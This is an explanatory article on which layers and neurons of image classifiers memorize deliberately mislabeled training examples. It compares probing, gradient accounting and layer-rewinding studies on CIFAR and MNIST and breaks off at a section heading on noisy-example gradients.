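# Which layers and neurons memorize mislabeled training examples

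## What it means to ask where a wrong label is stored

A neural network that classifies images learns from a training set of images, each labeled with a class. In most real training sets some labels are wrong, because annotators make mistakes and labels taken from web searches or crowdsourcing are even less reliable. A large network trained for long enough usually learns to reproduce the wrong labels along with the right ones. Researchers call this memorization, and several groups have tried to find out which part of the network is responsible. Their answers conflict, partly because asking where a wrong label is stored can mean at least three different questions.

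### Layers, weights and training

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the new list on. The weights are the multipliers in these sums. A neuron is a unit that produces one number in the new list, and that number is its activation. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of all its activations for that input. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides across the image and produces a map of activations called a channel. Studies that switch off parts of a network generally treat one channel as one neuron.

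Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, used a small network to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. The network takes in 784 pixel values and passes them through two layers of 512 neurons, then a final layer of ten, one for each digit. It has 669,706 adjustable numbers, about eleven for every training image. The first layer has 401,920 of them, the second has 262,656 and the last has only 5,130. The last layer outputs a score for each digit. The network predicts the digit with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between that score and the second highest.

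Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and the gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent then shifts all weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights of layer *l* = old weights of layer *l* − step size × gradient of the loss with respect to layer *l*

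In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent), and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The loss compares the scores with the label in the training data, whether or not that label is right, so the procedure cannot tell a mislabeled image from a correctly labeled one. The procedure also doesn't assign examples to layers. Every example in a batch can change the weights of every layer at once, and if wrong labels do end up in one part of the network, that is an unplanned result of training.

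### Wrong labels made on purpose

To study memorization, an experimenter has to know which labels are wrong, so they usually take a dataset with reliable labels and corrupt a known share of them. Each corrupted image then has a given label, which the network trains on, and a true label, which the experimenter keeps aside. Examples whose given label is correct are called clean, and the others are called noisy. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) changed 10% of labels to a randomly chosen incorrect class, a common setting.

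There are other ways to corrupt labels, and the same stated noise rate does not always produce the same share of wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes list four methods. An experimenter can draw the new label only from the incorrect classes, so that a 40% rate gives 40% wrong labels. Drawing from all ten classes gives about 36%, since one draw in ten lands on the true class. Shuffling the selected labels among themselves also leaves some of them correct by chance. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) corrupted their data this way in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* and kept the accidental matches in the permuted group. Pair-flip noise moves every selected label to the next class, so a mislabeled 3 is always a "4". The network could learn this pattern, but it still has to memorize which 3s are mislabeled.

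Random label noise is convenient because nothing in the other examples supports the wrong label. If a picture of a cat was randomly labeled "truck" and the network outputs "truck" for it, the network can only have learned that label from that one example. Natural labeling errors are harder to trace to single examples because annotators tend to confuse the same similar classes repeatedly, and a network may learn the confusion as a rule.

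### What counts as memorizing

When both the true label and the wrong given label are known, a single trained network has memorized a noisy example if it predicts the given label. It could instead predict the true label or a third class, so a fall in memorization does not by itself mean that the network now predicts the true label. A network can also match some wrong labels by chance. For example, if a network ignores the noise and misclassifies 10% of images, with errors spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes, it will match about 1.1% of the random wrong labels.

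Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first learned to predict the true labels, even for many of the noisy examples, and memorized the wrong ones later. This is the usual order, but it can reverse. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks fitted noisy labels slightly ahead of clean ones when each training step used the whole training set.

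Early work left the concept informal. Arpit, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, declined to define memorization and simply studied what networks do when they train on random data. The best-known formal definition is the leave-one-out one, which Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made measurable. For a training example *i* with given label *y*, it reads:

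memorization of *i* = Pr[network predicts *y* for *i*, after training on all the data] − Pr[network predicts *y* for *i*, after training on all the data except *i*]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. A score near 1 means that the network predicts the label correctly only if it was trained on that example. Measuring the scores directly is impractical, because a dataset of 50,000 examples would require millions of training runs for tolerable precision. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They used these same networks to score every example, comparing those trained on it with those that were not.

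The two definitions nearly coincide for a randomly mislabeled image, because no network would guess the label without having seen it. They can differ for correctly labeled images. For example, a photograph of a bee that looks unlike every other bee in the set can have a leave-one-out score near 1 even though its label is right. Feldman and Zhang found that both atypical and mislabeled examples had high scores, so a result about "memorized examples" in their sense need not hold for wrong labels alone.

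The leave-one-out score is also a property of a training procedure, averaged over many runs, and has no location in any one network. Feldman and Zhang found evidence about location while trying to save computing time. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 (50,000 training images in 100 classes), froze everything except the last layer, and retrained only that layer on 4,000 random subsets. If memorization happened in the last layer, the scores should have stayed about the same. Instead, the number of examples with scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 with full training to 38. The frozen layers had already been trained on every example with its label, and evidently they already separated the memorized images by labeled class. This is evidence against the last layer as the main site of memorization, but it doesn't show whether memorization happens just before that layer or much earlier.

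### Three questions in one

A researcher can find the layer at which a wrong label becomes readable by attaching a probe, a simple classifier that sees only one layer's representations, and checking which label it recovers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced a probe-based measure called prediction depth, the earliest layer from which all nearest-neighbor probes agree with the network's final prediction. Because probes only observe the network and don't change it, they can't show whether the network uses the information they recover for its answer. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports that networks that have memorized shuffled labels can still hold information about the true labels in their inner layers.

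One can also ask which weights the noisy examples change during training. The loss is a sum over examples, so its gradient is too, and one can compute the noisy examples' contribution to the gradient separately for each layer. Maini and colleagues call this gradient accounting. It measures how strongly noisy examples push on the weights, but not whether the final network depends on the resulting changes. Updates from clean and noisy examples may cancel, and a layer may change a lot without the wrong label depending on it.

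The remaining question is which weights the network needs in order to keep predicting the wrong label. Answering it requires an intervention. The researcher sets a neuron's activation to zero, or resets a layer's weights to their values from earlier in training (layer rewinding), and checks whether the network still predicts the wrong label. This comes closest to what people usually mean by storage. But each test changes only one part of the network, so if other parts can compensate, the network will keep predicting the wrong label in every test.

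### An illustration with three layers

An invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how much the answers can differ. A network processes one mislabeled image, and the margin of the wrong label over the true one is positive when the wrong label is ahead. The margin starts at −3. Each of three layers then adds 2, bringing it to −1, +1 and finally +3, so the network predicts the wrong label.

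Three sound methods lead to different conclusions about where this network stores the wrong label. A probe on each layer finds the true label ahead after layer 1 and the wrong one ahead after layer 2, so by the test of readability the memorization happens at layer 2. If each layer's contribution grew from 0 to 2 during training because of this image, accounting for the changes assigns each layer an equal third of the memorization. Removing layers shows that no single layer is needed, because the margin without any one layer is −3 + 4 = +1 and the network still predicts the wrong label. Removing any two layers lowers the margin to −3 + 2 = −1, and the network then predicts the true label.

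The methods can also give the same answer. If the layers instead contribute 1, 1 and 4, the final margin is still +3, but the memorization is concentrated in the layer that contributes 4.

| | Layers add 2, 2, 2 | Layers add 1, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin after layers 1, 2 and 3 | −1, +1, +3 | −2, −1, +3 |
| Wrong label first readable at | layer 2 | layer 3 |
| Share of the change in layers 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
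| Margin without layer 1 | +1 | +2 |
| Margin without layer 2 | +1 | +2 |
| Margin without layer 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Margin without layers 1 and 2 | −1 | +1 |

In the even network, the probe picks out layer 2 only because the total happens to cross zero there, even though layer 2 contributes no more than its neighbors. A probe result that points to a late layer could therefore reflect either real concentration in that layer or a slow accumulation across layers that crosses zero late.

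Real networks are seldom this additive. Later layers transform the output of earlier ones, so removing an early layer also changes what the later layers compute. The arithmetic is exact in some small cases, though. Liu and Lu write the scores of their single-hidden-layer network as a sum of one contribution per hidden neuron plus a constant, so the illustration applies directly to its neurons.

One could also look for a wrong label in directions, which are combinations of weight changes that can run through all the neurons of a layer. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) ranked the directions within each layer by how strongly the network's output reacts to them, and kept only the top ones. Their network had perfectly fitted CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. In one of its last convolutional layers, accuracy on clean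 images recovered fully with fewer directions than the wrong labels needed, and the network assigned some of the mislabeled images to their true class. The separation was weaker when the ranking used noisy examples. So a wrong label could be fairly well localized within a layer without being stored in any particular neuron.

### Late layers or the whole network

*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) described the findings on where memorization happens as conflicting, and *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2026) still calls them contradictory.

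Two papers from 2021 argued that memorization is concentrated in late layers, with early layers learning features that many images share and the last few attaching the arbitrary labels. Stephenson and colleagues based this on the geometry of the representations, and Baldock and colleagues based it on prediction depth. In 2023, Maini and colleagues argued that memorization is dispersed. They reported that a network can lose any one of most of its layers and still keep its wrong labels, that the layers that matter are generally not the last ones, and that each memorized example depends on a handful of neurons scattered across the network. The two sides relied in part on different methods, and the toy network shows how both could be right about what they measured. But the difference in methods can't fully explain the disagreement, because Stephenson's and Maini's groups both rewound individual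 layers and drew opposite conclusions.

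## Reading the label layer by layer with nearest neighbors

In 2021, Baldock and colleagues used nearest-neighbor probes to measure the prediction depth of individual images. A nearest-neighbor probe, which has no weights to train, finds the training images whose representations are closest to that of a given image and outputs their most common label. It therefore shows which images a layer has grouped together.

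Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) tried an earlier version of this idea in *DNN or k-NN*. They fitted nearest-neighbor probes and two kinds of linear classifier to every layer of a trained image network. The probes became gradually more accurate from layer to layer when the network had learned from real labels, but when it had learned from random labels, the memorized labels showed up only in the last layers. They reported accuracies over whole datasets, whereas Baldock and colleagues followed individual images.

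### Computing the prediction depth

For a trained network, the procedure has three steps:

1. Pass every training image through the network and store its representations at a series of points: the raw input, the output of successive layers, and the softmax, a final step that turns the scores into probabilities.
2. At each point, find the 30 training images closest to the image under study and take the most common label among them.
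3. Compare these labels with the network's final prediction, and record the earliest point from which they all agree with it.

If the probes predict cat, dog, cat, cat, dog, dog, and the network predicts "dog", the depth is 4, counting the input as 0. The early "dog" at point 1 doesn't count because the next probe predicts "cat" again. If all the probes agree with the network, the depth is 0. The softmax probe sometimes disagreed with the network, always for fewer than one image in 10,000, and Baldock and colleagues assigned those images no depth.

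The choice of 30 neighbors seems to matter little, since probes with 3, 10 and 30 neighbors had about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. Baldock and colleagues do not specify in the appendix whether a training image may count as its own neighbor. If it did, it would supply only one of 30 votes in the largest probe but one of 3 in the smallest, which should noticeably raise the smallest probe's accuracy on training images in early layers. They saw no such difference, which suggests that they left the image itself out.

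### CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels

The experiment tested how a network handles wrong labels. It used VGG16, a convolutional network whose layers form a simple chain, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels randomized. Training ran for 15,000 steps of 256 images, or about 77 epochs, without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images). The run was repeated with five random seeds.

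They then plotted the network's accuracy during training and the probes' accuracy from the input to the output of the trained network. For both, they scored the noisy images separately against their given labels and their true labels.

The two sets of curves looked similar. During training, the network learned in the usual order, true labels first and given labels later. In the finished network, early-layer probes classified mislabeled images by their true label, and late-layer probes by the given one. But this similarity is between average curves, so it doesn't show that the layers where the probes switch from true to given labels are the ones that changed late in training.

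### Why a random label can't be read early

Some of this result follows from how the probe works. If an experimenter redraws 40% of the labels uniformly over ten classes, an image keeps its true label with probability 0.64 and gets each of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.04. If an early layer places a cat photograph mislabeled "dog" among 30 other cats, about 19 of these neighbors carry the label "cat" (30 × 0.64 = 19.2), and about one carries each of the other labels (30 × 0.04 = 1.2). The chance that "dog" gets as many votes as "cat" is below two in a million.

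Early layers don't group images this neatly, but the conclusion holds for mixed neighborhoods too. If *n* of the 30 neighbors truly belong to a class, the expected number of votes for that class is

0.6 × *n* + 1.2

The noise shrinks the lead of the largest class but on average leaves it in front.

| True classes of the 30 neighbors | Votes for "cat" | Votes for "dog" | Votes for each other class |
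|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cats | 19.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 cats, 6 dogs, 12 spread over the other classes | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 cats, 24 dogs | 4.8 | 15.6 | 1.2 |

This calculation doesn't use the photograph's own label. An early probe would output "dog" only if the cat happened to look like a dog, as in the last row, regardless of which label the experimenter had drawn.

The formula holds only while a layer's grouping is unrelated to the noise. In a network that has memorized its labels, the grouping has to start following the noisy labels before the output. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so about 5,000 images are labeled "dog" after the redrawing: 3,200 dogs, 200 cats and 1,600 images from the other eight classes. The network has to output "dog" for all of them. Once a layer has grouped them together, nearly all the neighbors of the mislabeled cat are labeled "dog", and the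 probe also predicts "dog".

With random label noise, a nearest-neighbor probe will almost certainly find the true label in earlier layers and the given label in later ones, so the informative result is how deep in the network the images regroup by their given labels. The probe would have missed any trace of the wrong label that was too weak to change an image's neighbors.

The layer at which a label becomes readable can depend heavily on the probe. Baldock and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of the activations for each class. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it could separate the entire training set by label after the first convolution. But a probe this flexible can memorize the labels itself, which is a good reason to prefer nearest neighbors.

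### Two depths for one image

An image's prediction depth depends on whether the network trained on it. To compare the two cases, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of ResNet18, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They held out a random 10% of the images from each copy, so a typical image was held out from about 25 copies and used to train about 225. They then averaged each image's depth separately over the copies that trained on it and the copies that did not.

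For the cat labeled "dog", the two depths should be far apart. When the image is held out, the network hasn't been trained on the wrong label, so it predicts "cat". The early probes already predict "cat" too, so the depth is low. When the image is in the training set, the network ends up predicting "dog". The early probes still predict "cat", so they disagree with the final prediction and the depth is high.

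Combining low and high values gives four extreme types of image. The examples are from the class "bird".

| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
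| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabeled images belong to the second type, but so do correctly labeled images that look like another class. The two depths don't distinguish an airplane mislabeled "bird" from a bird that looks like an airplane. Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out score has the same limitation.

For the third type, the middle layers can be more accurate than the full network. Baldock and colleagues classified the 100 most extreme images, when held out, with the probe at layer 4. Its accuracy was 98%, compared with 25% for the full network. Much of this gap probably comes from how they chose the images. A low depth in training means that early probes tend to agree with the label, and a high depth when held out means that the network's final prediction tends to differ from those early probes. Choosing images with both properties favors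 cases where the early probes are right and the final prediction is wrong.

### Depth, time of learning and margin

Baldock and colleagues also compared an image's depth with when the network learned it, meaning the training step after which its prediction for the image no longer changed. For held-out images in VGG16 networks trained on the ordinary labels, the correlation was 0.70 on CIFAR-10, 0.77 on SVHN (photographed house numbers), 0.79 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.83 on CIFAR-100. Images learned later in training therefore tend to have predictions that settle in later layers, but these correlations don't directly measure the memorization of wrong labels.

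Test images whose predictions settle in later layers also tend to have smaller output margins. Across 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, an image's average depth had a correlation of −0.70 with its output margin, measured on a logarithmic scale. Slow accumulation across layers, as in the three-layer illustration, could produce this pattern.

Baldock and colleagues also made the margins small on purpose. They trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer using 4,096 images. The usual loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the prediction is right, so they replaced it with one that falls to zero as soon as the prediction is correct. They also took very small steps, each computed from the whole training set. The average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the training images formed class groups only in the very last layers. Neither change had this effect alone. The modified network was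 also less accurate (69.5% against 87.6%), and they cautioned that many unknown factors may have contributed. But they had not corrupted any labels, so the training method alone can cause late grouping.

Later work applied prediction depth to language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the tuned lens, a probe that learns to translate each layer's representation into a prediction of the next word. In Pythia 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, prediction depth correlated with time of learning on all 11 tasks tested, but the correlation coefficients ranged from 0.16 to 0.66, mostly lower than for images. These numbers may change with better probes, since *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes the lenses originally released as severely undertrained.

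### From "readable late" to "stored late"

Finding that a wrong label becomes readable in the last layers does not establish that those layers store it. The horse and deer experiment is one reason for doubt, and another is that the weights responsible for a regrouping can come well before the layer where a probe detects it. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) relies on a similar inference when it takes a low average depth to mean that fewer examples of a dataset require memorization.

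Suppose, for example, that a network places cats at −1 and dogs at +1 on one axis, and nearly all images at 0 on a second axis. The first layer has learned to detect an odd detail in one cat photograph mislabeled "dog", and it moves that photograph to 3 on the second axis. The photograph is then 3 away from the other cats and √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 away from the dogs. Its nearest neighbors are still cats, so the probe outputs "cat". The middle layers leave the positions unchanged, and the last layer adds the two coordinates. This puts the photograph at −1 + 3 = 2, which is 1 away from the dogs and 3 away from the other cats, so the probe outputs "dog".

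The prediction depth points to the last layer, although the only weights that single out this photograph are in the first. Undoing the change in either layer would restore the prediction "cat". Intervening on one layer at a time would therefore show that both matter, while the probe reveals only the last.

Baldock and colleagues credited Stephenson's group with the finding that later layers memorize. Their own evidence for it was that predictions settled in early layers are more consistent between networks and more often correct. They did not reset or remove any layers to see whether the wrong labels would disappear, and they warned against assuming that freezing the later layers would make a network generalize well.

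The true label can remain readable after the given label becomes readable. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy redrew 40% of the labels in MNIST and trained a network until it had fitted nearly all of them. Their probe finds the main directions in which each class's representations vary and assigns an image to the class whose directions fit it best. They built the probe from the corrupted labels, but in a middle layer it recovered the true label of over 90% of the training images. About 64% of the given labels were correct, so the probe must have recovered the true label for more than 70% of the mislabeled images. In many of their networks, the same kind of probe, applied to later layers, matched the given labels almost perfectly and still classified new images better than the network did.

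## Class geometry and the first rewinding experiment

The claim that late layers memorize comes mainly from a 2021 paper by Stephenson and colleagues. They first measured how well each layer separates the classes. They then restored individual layers to their weights from earlier in training to see whether this would undo the effects of memorization.

### Manifold capacity, radius and dimension

When a network processes many images of one class, their representations at a given layer form a cloud of points, one for each image, called the class manifold. A simple classifier can distinguish the classes when their manifolds are compact and far apart.

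Manifold capacity measures how easy the classes are to separate. For a layer with *N* neurons and images from *P* classes, a coin toss for each class puts all its images in either group A or group B. A flat boundary (a hyperplane) can separate the two groups for almost any outcome of the tosses when there are few classes per neuron, but almost never when there are many. The capacity is the value of *P*/*N* at which this switch happens. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) derived it for clouds of any shape.

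*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives the upper and lower limits of capacity. Capacity is 2 if all images of a class land on a single point, and 2/*M* if the layer scatters the *M* images of each class without regard to class. Stephenson and colleagues used 100 classes with 50 images each, so their limits are 0.04 and 2. A layer would need 2,500 neurons to separate the 100 classes at the lower limit (100 / 0.04) and 50 at the upper limit.

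The capacity depends mostly on the radius and dimension of the clouds. As Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, explain, the radius is the extent of the clouds relative to the distance between their centers, and the dimension is the number of directions they span. Both describe only the parts of a cloud that matter for separating it from others. For each outcome of the coin tosses, the best boundary depends on at most one point per cloud, its anchor point, and the radius and dimension measure how these anchor points spread out over many outcomes. For clouds with many dimensions,

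capacity ≈ (1 + 1/radius²) / dimension

In AlexNet, an image network trained on correct labels, the dimension fell from over 80 in early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from over 1.4 at the input to 0.8. By this formula, the capacity rises from about 0.02 to 0.13. Capacity also depends on how strongly the cloud centers correlate, since classes that lie in similar directions are harder to separate.

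### The same images under two labels

In the main experiment, Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-100 with half of the training labels shuffled. They trained the network for 1,000 epochs or until its training accuracy passed 99%. They used no weight decay, a penalty on large weights that can discourage memorization. They say they used no other regularization either, but their network specification includes dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, in two of the final layers. They repeated the analysis with ten random seeds.

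They then measured the class clouds separately for four sets of examples. The permuted and restored sets contain the same images, and the network always trained on their shuffled labels. The two sets differ only in the label that the analysis uses to sort the images into classes.

| Set | Images | Label used to form the clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | Training images with untouched labels | True label |
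| Permuted | Training images with shuffled labels | Given label |
| Restored | The same images as in the permuted set | True label |
| Test | Images not used in training | True label |

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the shuffle assigns the label "dolphin" to about 250 images. These come from all 100 classes, and probably only two or three show dolphins. If a layer groups images by what they show, the permuted "dolphin" cloud is a random mixture with a capacity near 0.04, while the restored dolphin cloud is compact. A layer that groups images by their given labels should produce the reverse.

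### Separation by layer

Stephenson and colleagues compared the network at its best epoch, when test accuracy peaked, with the network at the end of training. At the best epoch, the unpermuted, restored and test clouds looked the same in early layers and became easier to separate in deeper ones. The network therefore grouped even the mislabeled images by their true class. The permuted clouds stayed near the lower limit in every layer.

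By the last epoch, the permuted clouds had become much easier to separate, but only from the twelfth of the 13 convolutional layers onward. Their radius and dimension fell in the same layers. The restored clouds were harder to separate in those layers than at the best epoch, so the late layers were breaking up groups that earlier layers had formed correctly. The geometry in the early layers had hardly changed, and mislabeled images were still grouped with others of their true class.

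The pattern held over a wide range of noise rates, but it appeared at different depths in different networks. In ResNet18, the permuted clouds stayed at the lower limit until the last two measured layers. AlexNet showed a weaker rise over its last three. The change began earlier in a plain network with five hidden layers, trained on synthetic data, which separated the permuted clouds increasingly well after its second layer.

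The abrupt change in VGG16 may also be partly due to how image networks separate classes in general. Cohen, Chung and colleagues trained on correct labels and still found that most of the increase in capacity came in the last layers. The permuted clouds must also have low capacity wherever a layer still groups images by their true class, for the same reason that a nearest-neighbor probe can't find a random label in early layers. Capacity, like prediction depth, shows only where the given labels become readable.

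Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, used a different measure and also found that noise mostly affects the end of the network. They took each image's nearest neighbor in one representation and checked how near it was in another. In very wide networks, training with moderate label noise left the hidden representations almost equivalent to those learned from correct labels, while the output scores changed markedly. But they compared the representations of test images, so their result concerns how noise affects new images, not where the network keeps the wrong labels of its training images.

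The true classes can also be recovered from many networks that have fitted wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, recovered them with a linear probe. Copying the probe into the output weights often raised test accuracy immediately, though ResNet18 was a notable exception.

### Why wrong labels have little effect at first

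Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradients in every layer and ruled out vanishing gradients as the reason the early layers stayed unchanged. Training computes gradients backward from the output, and in some networks they shrink toward zero before reaching the first layers, which leaves those layers with too little gradient to memorize anything. Here, the early-layer gradients did not vanish, and they became small only well after the network had memorized the labels. During the last phase of training, permuted and unpermuted examples contributed similar amounts to the total gradient.

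They looked for the explanation at the start of training instead. For one example with given label *y* and a score *s* for each class, the usual loss is

loss = −*s*(*y*) + log(sum of exp(*s*(*c*)) over all classes *c*)

Only the first term involves the label, so the gradient splits into a label-dependent part and a label-independent part. Take a weight in the last layer that connects a feature *f* (one activation in the layer before) to the score for "dolphin". Early in training, when the classes are equally common, the two parts are approximately

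label-dependent part = −average of [(1 if the given label is "dolphin", otherwise 0) × (*f* − mean of *f*)]

label-independent part = average of [predicted probability of "dolphin" × (*f* − mean of *f*)]

where the averages run over all training images. An untrained network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 1/100, whatever the image. The label-independent part is then 1/100 times the average deviation of *f* from its own mean, which is zero.

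That leaves the label-dependent part, which adds up the deviations of all images labeled "dolphin". Suppose that *f* has a standard deviation of 1 and that dolphins average 0.5 above the mean. The 250 or so correctly labeled dolphins then have an average deviation of about 0.5. The 250 images that received the label in the shuffle are a random sample of all images, so their average deviation is typically only about 1/√250 ≈ 0.06 from zero. A single mislabeled image can change the weight as much as a correctly labeled one, but the changes from mislabeled images vary in sign and nearly cancel out.

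This is also why Stephenson and colleagues left images in the permuted set when shuffling happened to give them their true label. If they had removed these images, an image with the shuffled label "dolphin" would never show a dolphin, so the label would carry a little information about the image.

Their measurements agreed with this analysis. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the label-dependent gradient was larger from unpermuted examples than from permuted ones in every layer for about the first 150 epochs. Liu and colleagues had shown the same pattern in 2020 in a simple linear model, where correctly labeled examples dominate the gradient early in training and wrongly labeled ones dominate it later.

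Stephenson and colleagues derived this argument for gradient descent on the whole training set, but Liu and Lu observed the opposite order in that setting in 2026. Their main experiments used arithmetic tasks, but a three-layer network trained on MNIST also fit noisy labels faster than clean ones early in training. They attribute this to a larger gradient signal per example for noisy examples than for clean ones.

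The argument also explains the timing of memorization better than its location. For earlier layers, the formula has an extra factor for how strongly the scores react to that layer, but the contributions of mislabeled images still cancel. This doesn't imply that the network should later memorize them in its last layers. Stephenson and colleagues listed it as an open puzzle that early and late layers behave so differently despite similar gradient magnitudes. One possible clue is that the cancellation was weaker in the late layers of some networks. In AlexNet, for example, permuted examples produced a large label-dependent gradient in the last two layers even early in training.

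### Rolling back one layer at a time

If memorization happens mostly in the last layers, restoring their earlier weights should undo its effects. Stephenson and colleagues took a VGG16 network trained for 1,000 epochs and replaced one convolutional layer's weights with those from an earlier epoch. They left the other layers unchanged and did no further training. They measured accuracy on the training and test sets, and repeated the procedure for different layers and epochs. They adapted the test from Zhang, Bengio and Singer, who had reset single layers of trained networks to earlier weights.

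Rewinding the last convolutional layer to a suitable epoch brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the level the network had reached at its best epoch. Late layers generally gave better test accuracy when rewound to some earlier epoch than with their final weights. Rewinding early layers gave no such improvement at any epoch, and test accuracy came closer to its final, reduced level the later the epoch their weights came from.

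Repeated runs of VGG16 gave the same trends, and AlexNet and ResNet18 showed similar ones. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a substantial part of the lost test accuracy. In ResNet18, rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect, and rewinding the last layer worked best when it was returned to its random starting weights. ResNets have connections that carry a layer's input past it, which may be why the network did not need anything this layer had learned.

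Stephenson and colleagues report that, measured by training accuracy, early-layer weights took longer to settle than late-layer weights. The network could still fit the training set with older weights in its late layers, but it needed relatively recent weights in its early layers. This would not be expected if the late layers alone held the memorized labels, because the network learns those labels last.

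But this accuracy combines permuted and unpermuted examples, each half of the training set. A training accuracy of 75%, for example, could mean that the network still fits all the unpermuted examples and half of the permuted ones, or three-quarters of each. Measuring how many wrong labels the network still fits after rewinding requires scoring the permuted examples separately.

### Test accuracy and memorized labels

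The rewinding result is good evidence that late changes to the last convolutional layer cause much of the damage to test accuracy. It is weaker evidence that this layer stores the wrong labels, because test accuracy can recover while the network still predicts those labels.

Suppose the trained network predicts the wrong label of a memorized image by a margin of 3 over the true label, and misclassifies a test image by a margin of 0.5. If rewinding a layer shifts both margins by 1 toward the true class, the network classifies the test image correctly but still predicts the wrong label of the memorized image by a margin of 2. Test accuracy could therefore rise considerably while the network retains every memorized label.

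Baygorrea and Gomes avoided this ambiguity by tracking three quantities separately: the share of mislabeled images for which the network predicts the given label, the share for which it predicts the true label, and test accuracy. In their MNIST networks, test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorization started only later, somewhere from epoch 10 to epoch 12, and was half complete between epochs 18 and 23. At epoch 5, with 60% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the true label for about 94% of the mislabeled images and the given label for at most 3%. They did not rewind any layers, but taking the same three measurements after rewinding would show whether the network had stopped predicting the wrong labels and what it predicted instead.

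The comparison between early and late layers also has a problem, because later layers have adapted to the final weights of earlier ones. Rewinding an early layer creates a mismatch that may lower accuracy on all images and hide any benefit from undoing memorization. The last convolutional layer has only three layers after it, so rewinding it causes less disruption. So the fact that rewinding early layers did not restore test accuracy is weak evidence that they took no part in memorizing.

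The experiment also never rewound the three final linear layers, which hold more than half of the network's weights (about 19 million of 34 million, calculated from its specification). These layers could evidently still classify new images correctly, since the network worked well when a convolutional layer before them was rewound, but they might still contribute to the wrong predictions on memorized images. Ketha and Ramaswamy improved test accuracy in other networks by replacing the output weights, so an improvement after changing one layer does not show that the damage arises only in that layer.

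In 2023, Maini and colleagues repeated the rewinding experiment and measured accuracy on the mislabeled examples themselves. They found that rewinding the final layers had little effect on this accuracy.

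## Rewinding and retraining single layers

Maini and colleagues used three methods to test whether particular layers memorize a network's wrong labels. For each layer, they compared the gradients from clean and noisy examples, rewound the layer's weights to an earlier point in training, and retrained the layer on clean examples only. A layer is redundant if the network still predicts the memorized labels without what that layer learned.

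### Resetting layers in networks without label noise

The rewinding test comes from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), in which Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained networks on correct labels, returned one layer at a time to its random starting weights, and measured test error without further training. In a network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST, accuracy collapsed when they reset the first layer but hardly changed when they reset any other. When they instead gave a layer new random weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing for every layer. The network could therefore do without what any one later layer had learned, but only if that layer had its original starting weights, presumably because the first layer had adapted to them.

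"Are All Layers Created Equal?" called a layer critical if resetting it destroyed accuracy and ambient if resetting it made little difference. The 2022 journal version calls ambient layers "robust". In VGG networks the critical layers were near the input, while in ResNets they were spread through the network. Plain networks had more robust layers when the layers were wider, though this effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on the easier MNIST. More layers seem to go nearly unused when a network has spare capacity.

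These networks had no wrong labels to memorize, so they are a useful baseline for the 2021 rewinding study. A VGG network can evidently lose what its late layers learned and still classify new images well. It is therefore unsurprising that VGG16 kept working when Stephenson and colleagues rewound one of its late layers, and only the rise in test accuracy needs memorization as an explanation.

### How hard noisy examples push on each layer

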